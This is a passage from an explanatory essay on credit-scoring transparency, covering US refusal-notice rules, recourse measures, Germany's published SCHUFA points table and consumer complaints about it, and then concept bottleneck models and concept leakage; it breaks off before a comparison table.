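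In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including some on the duty to explain refusals. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists a 2022 circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on how lenders should use the regulation's sample forms. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Withdrawing a circular does not change the regulation it explains, so a lender using a black-box model must still give applicants specific reasons.

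### Accurate reasons that an applicant cannot use

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such reasons would help. Their responsiveness score for an input is the share of allowed changes to that input alone that would lead to approval:

*μⱼ*(*x*) = P(*f*(*x* + *a*) = approve | *a* is an allowed change to input *j*)

In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, and age scores 0.

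The team then produced lists of four reasons for every refused applicant in the same three datasets. The table covers logistic regression. Its first column gives the share of applicants for whom no change to a single input would reverse the refusal, so no method could have included such an input in its list. The other columns give the share whose list contained no such input.

| Data | No single change works | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable inputs only |
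|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German Credit | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

Most of SHAP's failures were unavoidable on the FICO data but avoidable on German Credit, where about three-quarters of applicants could have won approval by changing a single input that SHAP's explanations never included. Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, helped only partly, because changing many of the remaining inputs would not have made enough difference.

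These failures can occur even when SHAP describes the model accurately. For a linear model, with all applicants as the background sample, the share SHAP assigns to an input is essentially the applicant's points for that input minus the average applicant's. This is the second method in the official commentary, so a lender who applied that method to a fully readable model would probably produce similar lists.

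The figures overstate how useless the lists are. If an applicant must reduce two debts to qualify, a notice that names both is helpful, but the test counts it as a failure. The team also assumed applicants cannot change the external risk estimate in the FICO data. That estimate would probably improve as they paid off debt, so the true share with no recourse may be below 22.2%. But the test also ignored personal obstacles such as illness or caring for a relative.

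Readable models have an advantage when the reason given for a refusal doesn't specify which way the applicant should change something, or by how much. In a further test on Give Me Some Credit, an XGBoost model refused someone who was using 99% of their credit limit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could qualify only by earning at least $581 less. A scorecard whose points move in one direction, like the Duke team's model, rules out such cases.

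Cheon and colleagues propose listing only the inputs that an applicant could change to reverse the refusal, and alerting developers or regulators when no change by the applicant would alter the prediction. They would consider withholding the explanation from applicants in that position. In the United States that would conflict with the duty to give the actual reasons, which the applicant might need to contest the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice about the easiest change could hide that a refusal depended mainly on something like race. A lender could avoid the conflict by sending the actual reasons with a separate statement saying which changes would be enough for approval, or that none would be.

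### Is the change worth making?

An applicant can change an input without becoming any more likely to repay. For example, the German Credit options include getting a telephone, and under the full model for Give Me Some Credit, the options for one 28-year-old included having one more payment 60 to 89 days late. A lender that rewarded such changes would approve people who then default, which also harms the borrowers. A lender may therefore have a good reason to use inputs that applicants cannot change, since they can protect against this kind of manipulation.

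A transparent model can also shut applicants out of credit by giving them a refusal that nothing they do can change. Lenders learn who repays only from the people they approve, as Kothari and colleagues point out, so these applicants can never show, by repaying a loan, that the refusal was a mistake.

Barocas and colleagues raise a different objection, that an action taken to change one input may change others too. Someone told to earn more might take a better-paid job and reset their length of employment, which also counts towards the score. Waiting for a raise would improve both. The advice also depends on how the lender compares changes in different inputs. If one lender treats a year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another treats it as equivalent to $10,000, they may recommend different changes to the same person.

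Advice that helps an applicant get credit can harm them in other ways. For example, staying in a job to lengthen an employment record is bad advice for someone who needs a new employer's health insurance. To account for this, the lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would be a serious invasion of privacy.

A published scorecard avoids much of this difficulty. Applicants can see every line, including those they must not make worse, and choose the change that suits them without telling the lender anything. Lenders with secret models are reluctant to offer as many options, because enough of them would let outsiders reconstruct the model. But publication doesn't stop the lender from replacing the card before the applicant finishes making the change. Some scholars therefore argue that the law should treat advice about what to change as a promise, and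 Barocas and colleagues leave open whether it should.

### When one group has further to go

Recourse can be harder for one group even when the average cost is the same. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, point out that the usual comparison covers only people the model refuses, and so ignores how many of them there are. They propose multiplying the average cost by the refusal rate:

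expected cost for a group = average cost among those refused × share of the group refused

In the earlier bank example, the bank refused 24% of group A and 48% of group B. If recourse takes the same effort, 0.20, for every refused applicant, the usual test finds no difference between the groups. But the expected effort across all applicants is 0.048 in group A and 0.096 in group B.

A stricter measure, social burden, counts only people who would have repaid and so should not have had to change anything. The bank wrongly refused 10% of such people in group A and 27% in group B, which gives burdens of 0.020 and 0.053. Barrainkua and colleagues also offer a training method that requires no data on group membership. In their experiments, it reduced this burden for every group without lowering overall accuracy.

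These measures still depend on how well the cost reflects real effort. In a partly simulated loan study, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gave applicants personal limits on what they could change. Limits correlated only with race added to existing differences between the sexes, and non-white women received the costliest and least plausible recommendations. An audit that assumed everyone could make the same changes would have missed part of the gap.

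An applicant who wanted to challenge such a gap in court would normally rely on the doctrine of disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) does not list refusal notices among the rule's three main areas. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

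The rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the legal organisations representing them. If the rule survives, a lender whose scorecard leaves far more people in one group without recourse will still have to send each of them accurate reasons, but in the bureau's view the Act will not require the lender to justify the difference.

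## Germany's twelve-criterion credit score

Germany's largest credit bureau has published the points table for its scorecard, whereas American lenders can keep theirs secret as long as they give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal.

SCHUFA is a private credit bureau that collects data on how people handle bills and loans, and sells scores based on those data to banks, phone companies and retailers. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score, from 100 to 999, that adds up points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

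### What the new score replaced

Critics had long called SCHUFA's old score a black box. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a regional consumer advice centre, reports that SCHUFA's older scores used logistic regression, so they were probably opaque more because they were secret than because they were complex. An outsider who knew the weights could have recalculated a score, though not quickly.

Sources disagree about how many inputs there were. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas), a client briefing from PwC's German law firm, gives about 250, as does *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) gives about 100. BIIA, a trade association, writes that SCHUFA now uses "twelve out of 250 possible criteria", which suggests that the pool held 250 criteria and that any one score used fewer.

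None of the twelve new criteria includes a person's date of birth, which SCHUFA says the old inputs could include. SCHUFA also says it does not store nationality or ethnic origin.

Before the change, SCHUFA sold six scores to different industries and showed consumers a seventh, the "basic score", which did not match any of the six. A customer could therefore be refused because of a score they had never seen. The new score is meant to replace all seven.

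The effect on accuracy is hard to judge. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this, but SCHUFA's statement includes no AUC or error rate for the old or new score. Huertas also warns that using fewer inputs may make the score less precise, and that lenders may need other data to compensate.

SCHUFA's published figures show 83% of people staying in the same score class, 9% moving up and 8% moving down. These figures measure how closely the new score agrees with the old one, not how well either predicts default. The American cases leave open whether the new score predicts default as well as the old one, since short models matched complex ones on the FICO loans but not in Kentucky.

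### The points table

The points for nine of the criteria below come from SCHUFA's explanations. The ranges for the other three (new instalment loans, the longest remaining loan term and the newest credit line) come from Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany. The last two columns are judgements based on how each criterion works, not on measured differences between groups.

| Criterion | Points | Can a person change it within a year? | Linked to age or migration? |
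|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None 264; settled 100, after one year 135, after two years 152; unpaid: no score | Partly, by paying | No obvious link |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | None 117; one 82; two 44; three or more 0 | Yes, by not applying | Recent migration |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | None or one 99; two 71; three 40; four or more 0 | Partly, since firms decide when to inquire | Recent migration |
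| Age of current address | Under 7 months 0; 7 months 6; 10 years 63; 15 years 75; 20 years 94 | No, only time | Both |
| Age of oldest credit card | No card 24; under 6 months 0; 6 months 14; 1 year 23; 5 years 59; 10 years 74; 15 years 81 | No, only time | Both |
| Age of oldest bank contract | No contract 18; under 3 months 0; 3 months 3; 1 year 12; 4 years 23; 10 years 49; 20 years 69 | No, only time | Both |
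| Instalment loans taken out in the past 12 months | Up to 66 | Yes, by taking out none | No obvious link |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | Partly, by repaying early | No obvious link |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | Yes 55; no 0 | Rarely | Both |
| Identity check | Reported 38; not reported 0 | Yes | No obvious link |
| Newest credit line | 0 to 36 | Mostly only time | No obvious link |
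| Status of instalment loans | Open or badly ended 0; none 9; repaid 19 | Partly, if a loan is nearly repaid | No obvious link |

The maximum points add up to 999. The lowest score is 100, because a settled default still gets 100 points. A person with an unpaid default gets no score at all, and SCHUFA tells the firm only that the default exists. A firm can report a debt only if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed it and has failed to pay after at least two written reminders. Once the person pays, they get a score again, but with 164 fewer points than someone with no default. The record stays on file for another three years.

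SCHUFA says that people can calculate their own score without statistical expertise. The arithmetic is simple, but the counting rules take some care. For example, the address criterion has a grace period, so a person who has lived somewhere for a year and 30 days still counts as having lived there for less than a year.

### A newcomer and a settled customer

Two hypothetical customers have never missed a payment. The newcomer is 24 and moved to Germany five months ago. They opened a current account with an overdraft and got a credit card in the same week, which counts as one inquiry. Two other firms have since checked their credit. The settled customer is 50 and has lived at the same address for 12 years. They have a mortgage, a 16-year-old credit card and a 22-year-old bank account, and they repaid a car loan long ago. No firm has checked their credit in the past year.

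| Criterion | Newcomer | Settled customer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 264 |
| Account and card inquiries | 82 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking | 71 | 99 |
| Age of current address | 0 | 63 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 | 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 3 | 69 |
| Mortgage | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 38 | 38 |
| Status of instalment loans | 9 | 19 |
| Total for nine criteria | 467 | 805 |

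Neither customer is repaying an instalment loan or has a separate credit line, so the other three criteria should add the same number of points to both totals, at most 163. According to Expatica, the top class starts at 776 points. The settled customer is already in it, and the newcomer cannot reach it even with all 163.

The gap is 338 points, and 210 come from the three criteria that measure how long a person has had an address, a credit card and a bank contract. The three are worth up to 244 points together, nearly as much as a record with no payment defaults. The mortgage accounts for another 55. SCHUFA justifies this criterion by noting that people with mortgages default less often, partly because banks examine them thoroughly first. That makes it a reasonable predictor, but people who can't afford a home have no way to earn these points.

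This newcomer is better off than the one on the invented scorecard, who could do almost nothing to win approval. If this newcomer makes no applications for a year, both kinds of inquiry no longer count, which adds 63 points. As the card and account get older, they add 32 points, and the longer time at the same address adds at least 6, bringing the score to at least 568. Most of the remaining gap will take a decade or more to close.

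The table also shows that some ordinary steps lower a score before they raise it. A person with no credit card gets 24 points, because SCHUFA sees no credit risk in not having one. Getting a first card cuts this to zero for six months, and if the person had made no other applications that year, the inquiry takes off another 35 points. After a year the card earns 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. Similarly, a first bank contract earns 12 points after a year, compared with 18 for having none. Someone who plans to borrow soon can see from the table that this is a bad time to get a card, which they would have had to guess if the scoring were secret.

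### Complaints from consumers

The June 2026 vzbv analysis draws on detailed descriptions of cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. The centres write up especially striking cases, and vzbv says these cannot show how common such problems are among people seeking advice or in the population.

Many complaints concerned scores that fell although nothing in the person's finances had changed. One person had more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts, and felt harmed by a score of 695. The table helps explain this score, since none of the twelve criteria records income or savings. The person could also use it to work out on which criteria they lost the missing 304 points.

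However, explaining why someone was rated better under the old system would require the old formula as well as the table. SCHUFA has told people that the two scores are not comparable, which is true but does not help anyone who wants to know what changed. If 8% of the 68 million people on file moved down a class, more than five million people were affected, and even a small share of them could produce a steady stream of complaints.

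Other people objected to losing points for ordinary or prudent behaviour, such as moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Someone who moves after 20 years at one address loses 94 points. Someone who closes a 20-year-old account and opens one at a cheaper bank can lose 69 points for contract age and 35 for the inquiry, unless they have another old bank contract. Data protection law may prevent SCHUFA from counting closed contracts indefinitely, and vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

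Customers have even less influence over inquiries from shops and phone companies. SCHUFA says that each company decides whether to check a customer's credit, and an unusually large number of orders can trigger a check. People can therefore lose points even if they pay every bill on time.

A 22-year-old complained that the score treats normal features of being young as signs of risk. The points support at least part of this complaint. Even someone who got a credit card and a bank contract on their eighteenth birthday would, at 22, fall more than 68 points short of the maximum on these two criteria. The score no longer uses date of birth, but it still depends on age, because a 22-year-old cannot have a 15-year-old credit card in their own name.

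### SCHUFA's replies

SCHUFA defends the criteria as predictors, citing statistics showing that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It says that defaults are also more frequent among people who apply for many accounts or cards within a year. Several inquiries within 28 days count as one, so according to SCHUFA, comparing offers does not repeatedly lower the score. SCHUFA also says that inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, down from 40% in the old score for banks. This is consistent with the table, in which the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points.

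SCHUFA says the new score improves faster when people pay reliably, which may help younger customers. In its guidance on improving a score, SCHUFA advises people to choose financial products they can keep for a long time and to take out one large loan instead of several small ones.

These replies are reasonable as far as prediction goes. But SCHUFA's explanations of the criteria give no default rates, so outsiders can't tell whether a recent move justifies losing 94 points or 20. And because the points reflect an average, someone who moves for a better job loses as many as someone who moves because they could no longer pay the rent, though only the second is in financial trouble.

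To find out whether the score underrates young people or recent immigrants who would repay, someone would have to compare false positive rates between groups. SCHUFA could do this for age, because it holds dates of birth, but it doesn't store nationality and would need other data to make that comparison.

Some of the complaints were about service. One person got no answer to a letter asking SCHUFA for information and a correction. Another wanted to correct the age of their address, and SCHUFA asked for a registration certificate, which costs money. With the published table, SCHUFA customers can calculate exactly how many points they lose because of a wrong date, whereas Glenn Rodríguez could not show that a wrong entry had changed his COMPAS score. But they still depend on SCHUFA to correct the date, and the free online account shows new data and scores only once a quarter.

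### When a different score decides

SCHUFA promised that companies and consumers would see the same score. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that lenders can also buy other scores. According to IT Finanzmagazin's summary of their findings, *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), banks can already get a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, and SCHUFA plans further specialised models. Business customers can also buy extra data from a pool of up to 40 items, such as how many loans a person has or how much they owe on loans and leases. Consumer advocates were disappointed, according to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), whose headline calls the extra scores "invisible".

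SCHUFA denied that it lacks transparency, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). IT Finanzmagazin is sharply critical of SCHUFA's conduct but accepts that banks need more than one score. A bank that judged a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan would manage its risks badly. Mortgage scores are also not new, since Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg lists one among SCHUFA's older scores. The objection is that SCHUFA advertised a single score that everybody can read and did not make equally clear that lenders might base their decision on a different one.

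The old scores are also still in use. Huertas reports that by March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched to the new one. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they can switch, and SCHUFA will keep both systems available until the end of 2028. Until then, a customer who calculates their new score correctly may still be refused because of an old one.

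A readable score is still useful in that situation, because all the scores draw on SCHUFA's records. A customer who finds somebody else's default on their record can have it removed, which should help whichever score the lender uses. The points are a less reliable guide to what to do next. Someone hoping for a mortgage might put off opening an account to save 35 points, without knowing whether the mortgage score counts such inquiries. Paying off a car loan might help more, but they have no points table for the mortgage score to check this.

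A study described by idw, a German science news service, found that a credit bureau's information matters less when people apply to their own bank than when they buy from an online retailer that barely knows them. It also found that a reported default influences lenders more than the score does. The new table is therefore likely to be most useful to people buying on account from an unfamiliar shop, and less useful to those seeking a large loan from their own bank.

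### The right to an explanation

SCHUFA describes its reform as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators think European court rulings had left it little choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. A credit bureau could argue that it only supplies a number and the lender decides. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

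Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where it is allowed, the person can demand a human review, give their own view and contest the result. These rules may not apply if a bank employee really weighs up the application and the score is only one factor.

The regulation also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the court held in case C-203/22 that handing over a complicated formula does not satisfy this right, and suggested that a bureau might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Anyone can work this out from a points table by subtraction. According to Huertas, people must be able to learn the main factors, their relative weight and the general method, but the bureau need not always disclose the full algorithm.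 vzbv points out that a company cannot refuse simply by declaring everything a trade secret, because it must disclose the relevant information if there is a dispute.

These rulings are not limited to the scores a company chooses to publish. If a bank relies heavily on SCHUFA's mortgage score, the reasoning in C-634/21 should apply to that score too, and a refused borrower should be able to ask how it works. But the borrower would have to know that the score exists, ask for the information and perhaps go to court.

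German courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA had to tell people who asked about their scores. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned earlier judgments on this, and a court in Dresden must now rehear four cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The cases almost certainly concern the old score, since they had already passed through the lower courts.

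A month later, on 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect. SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa*. According to vzbv, the section is the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany. It sets requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use, while individuals still enforce their rights through the GDPR.

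The published table for the twelve-criterion score already gives the weight of every criterion, not just the most important ones. The rule could make more difference to the scores that people cannot see. In June, before the reports about the mortgage score, vzbv asked whether section 37a would reliably cover every score that credit bureaus sell, and how legislators could close any gap.

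## Knee X-rays and birds: how concept bottleneck models work and what they cost

SCHUFA can print a points table because each criterion, such as the age of a bank account, already means something to a reader. A single pixel in an image has no such fixed meaning. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 262,144 brightness values, and a table that gave points for each would fail because the same pixel can show bone in one patient and background in the next, so no fixed number of points could be right for both. Neural networks handle this by combining pixels into edges, textures and shapes over many layers, but nobody can follow the resulting computation.

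A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes part of this process readable. A neural network converts the image into values for a short list of concepts people can name, such as "bone spur". A second, smaller model then predicts the outcome from those values alone. Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary networks soon predicted better. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

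### Training the two parts

Every training image needs a label for the outcome, *y*, and a label for each concept, *c*. Let *g* be the network that turns an image *x* into concept values, and *f* the model that turns those values into a prediction. The whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Let *L* be the penalty for a wrong outcome and *M* the penalty for wrong concepts, added up over all of them. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

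1. Independent training fits *g* by minimising *M*(*g*(*x*), *c*) and fits *f* separately by minimising *L*(*f*(*c*), *y*), so *f* learns from the true concepts.
2. Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, then fits *f* by minimising *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), so *f* can adjust to the mistakes that *g* tends to make.
3. Joint training fits both at once by minimising *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λM*(*g*(*x*), *c*).

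*λ* sets how much the concepts matter in joint training. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept. A very large *λ* gives the same result as sequential training. The team set *λ* to 1 for the knee X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Joint training is the only method in which the outcome labels can alter the concept values.

### One knee

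The knee data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists graded the severity of the disease in each X-ray, and the model had to predict that grade on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts covered bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the gap between the bones, each at a particular place in the knee.

The following invented example uses four of these concepts and a weighted sum for the second step.

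| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 0.1 |
| Narrowed gap, inner side | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs on the thigh bone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs on the shin bone | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hardened bone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Predicted grade | | | 1.7 |

The nearest grade is 2. A radiologist checks the image, sees that the "spur" on the thigh bone is a flaw in the picture, and changes its value to 0. The total falls to 1.1, which rounds to grade 1. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention. A radiologist can't correct an ordinary network this way, because no single number inside it stands for bone spurs.

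The real knee model was harder to read than this because its second step was a small neural network with three layers. A doctor could see the ten concept values and try out changes, but could not read off any weights. When the researchers replaced this step with a weighted sum, as in the bird model, corrections improved the predictions less, and they could not explain why.

### The results in 2020

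The bird dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the prediction errors. For the knees, the error is roughly the typical distance between the model's predicted grade and the radiologists' grade.

| Model | Knees: error in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| CBM, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
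| CBM, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept models were at least as accurate as the standard network on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On the bird images, every concept model was less accurate than the standard network, although joint training closed most of the gap.

The knee result may make the method look better than it is. Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. Radiologists had also assessed most of the concepts only in people who met the standard X-ray threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Part of the link between concepts and grade therefore comes from how the researchers filled in the missing labels.

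Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model gained most when all ten were correct, because its second step had learned from true values, but it was slightly worse without corrections. Software made the corrections by copying true values from the dataset, with no radiologist involved, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a real benefit would require studies with people.

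On the birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the software had corrected several groups of attributes. This test was also unusually easy. The crowdworkers who labeled the attributes were not bird experts and sometimes disagreed, so the team took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A full set of correct attributes therefore identifies the species, and correcting all of them amounts to telling the model which species it is.

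Two further experiments support building concepts into the model over looking for them afterwards. When the team tried to read the bird attributes from the finished standard network's internal values, 9.3% were wrong, compared with 3.4% for the sequential CBM. The team also pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint CBM misidentified 48.2%. A wing attribute appears on many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a less useful clue to the attribute than to the species.

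### Fewer labels and wider bottlenecks

Labelling every concept in every training image is expensive, particularly when the labellers are doctors. Label-free versions avoid this by taking the concepts from large pretrained models. For example, the language model GPT-3 supplied a list of 143 attributes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega later used this list in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) points out that label-free models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests. Label-free models also need a pretrained model that covers the subject, which may not exist for a specialised medical field.

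A post-hoc CBM needs less training and fewer labels because it starts from a finished network. The developer freezes the network and trains a concept predictor and an outcome predictor on its last internal layer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the converted model makes the predictions itself. According to Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, to reach competitive accuracy it usually needs an extra connection that bypasses the concepts.

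Such a bypass is known as a side channel. It adds unnamed values to the list of concepts, and the second step uses both. Concept embedding models instead replace each concept's single number with a long list of numbers, which has room for details that a yes or no would lose. Both designs address a weakness of strict bottlenecks, which cannot compensate when the list of concepts lacks one that the task requires.

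*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured that weakness by removing concepts from the bird data and from AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table shows accuracy in October 2026, before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
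| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| The team's side-channel model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Weighted sum of the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With a full list of concepts, the strict model is about as accurate as the black box. With a short list, its accuracy is 17 points below the black box's on the birds and 24 points below on the animals, but adding embeddings or a side channel recovers nearly all of the loss.

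### How large is the gap now?

Whether concept models still lose accuracy on birds depends heavily on the black box that a team chooses for comparison.

| Study | Black box | Most accurate concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, 2020 | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, 2025 | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| Galliamov and colleagues, February 2026 | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| Marcou and colleagues, October 2026 | 68.6% | 71.8% |

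The concept models' accuracies span about 8 points and the black boxes' span 23. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different networks, training schedules and lists of concepts. But a concept model that beats a 69% black box is still 14 points less accurate than the best black box, at 92%. Someone who only wants to identify birds would compare it with that one. Differences of a few points may reflect only the set-up, since Marcou's black box scored four points lower on the version with fewer concepts even though it uses no concepts.

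On the animal photographs, the best concept model in each of the three recent studies came within one point of the black box's accuracy. On aPY, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals, Galliamov and colleagues' best concept model reached 87.9%, compared with 86.6% for the black box.

### What 0.62 can mean when 0.58 means something else

These accuracies count as a success for interpretable models only if the predictions come from the concepts alone. With concept leakage, the predictions come partly from extra information hidden in the concepts' values.

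Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species, A and B, and its only concept is "black wings". In both species, 60% of birds have them. The photographs are too dark to show the colour, so the best estimate is 0.60 for every bird. The beaks are clearly different, but beak shape is not on the list. After joint training, the network gives birds of species A a value of 0.62 and birds of species B a value of 0.58. The second step then calculates

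chance of species A = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(*p* − 0.60)))

where *p* is the value for black wings. At 0.62 the chance is 88%, and at 0.58 it is 12%, so the model identifies every bird correctly. Anyone reading the explanation would see "black wings: probably" in both cases and conclude that the model had recognised the species from its wings.

Joint training favours this arrangement because moving the values from 0.60 to 0.62 and 0.58 raises the usual penalty for wrong concepts by less than 0.001 per bird, while the penalty for wrong species falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

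Now an expert identifies the wing colour from a better photograph and enters 1 for black or 0 for any other colour. The formula gives species A for every 1 and species B for every 0. Since wing colour is unrelated to species here, the corrections cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every one of them is accurate.

Rounding each value to yes or no before the second step would remove this signal, because 0.62 and 0.58 both become "yes", but a network could instead learn to encode a signal in values on either side of 0.50. Galliamov and colleagues measured some leakage in models with rounded concepts too.

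Koh and colleagues had already seen a hint of the problem in 2020. They trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with *λ* at 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight, and found that replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse.

### Measuring the leak

One definition of leakage compares accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

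leakage = accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts

or zero if the difference is negative. In the wing example, the true colours allow 50% accuracy and the model reaches 100%, so the leakage is 50 points. Marcou's results for animals with nine concepts give about 16 points for the concept embeddings (91.9% against 76.2%), although a weighted sum may not be the best possible use of the true concepts.

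This definition misses leakage when a model also makes mistakes about its concepts. With 22 bird concepts, embeddings scored 64.8%, below the 84.9% that the true concepts allow, so by this definition their leakage would be zero. But they beat the yes-or-no model by 17 points with the same concepts, which suggests that the embeddings carry extra information.

Almudévar and colleagues looked for the extra information directly. They withheld some features of each image from the list of concepts, trained the models, then tested how well another network could recover the withheld features from the concept values. They measured the share of uncertainty about those features that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. For ordinary CBMs, the share was 28% on pictures of a robot arm holding an object, 18% on computer-generated rooms, 18.5% on CIFAR-10, 3.8% on birds and 1.4%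 on animals.

In the computer-generated rooms, the values also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, which had no bearing on the task. Information can therefore leak even when training doesn't reward it, because the usual training does nothing to remove it. Concept embeddings let through even more on the robot-arm pictures, 43% compared with 35% for an ordinary network with no concepts.

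The robot-arm task also shows that a CBM's concepts may explain little of its prediction, even when they describe the image accurately. The ordinary CBM identified the object's shape 99.9% of the time. Models that passed on only yes-or-no values for the same concepts did so 24% of the time. Most of the CBM's accuracy therefore came from information that a person reading its list of concepts could not see.

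### Making the bottleneck real

Almudévar and colleagues, whose work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, conclude that CBMs never had a true bottleneck. Training requires each value to predict its concept, but nothing stops the value from carrying other information as well. Their remedy adds a third penalty:

loss = outcome penalty + *β* × concept penalty + *γ* × Σ (*zⱼ* − *tⱼ*)²

Here *zⱼ* is the unrounded number behind concept *j*, and *tⱼ* is a fixed target of 3 if the image has the concept and −3 if it does not. Deviations from these targets raise the loss, which leaves less room to encode other information in *zⱼ*. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probabilities 0.62 and 0.58 are only 0.17 apart on the log-odds scale, so this noise would hide the difference between them.

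The table compares an ordinary CBM with the same kind of model under the strongest penalty tested.

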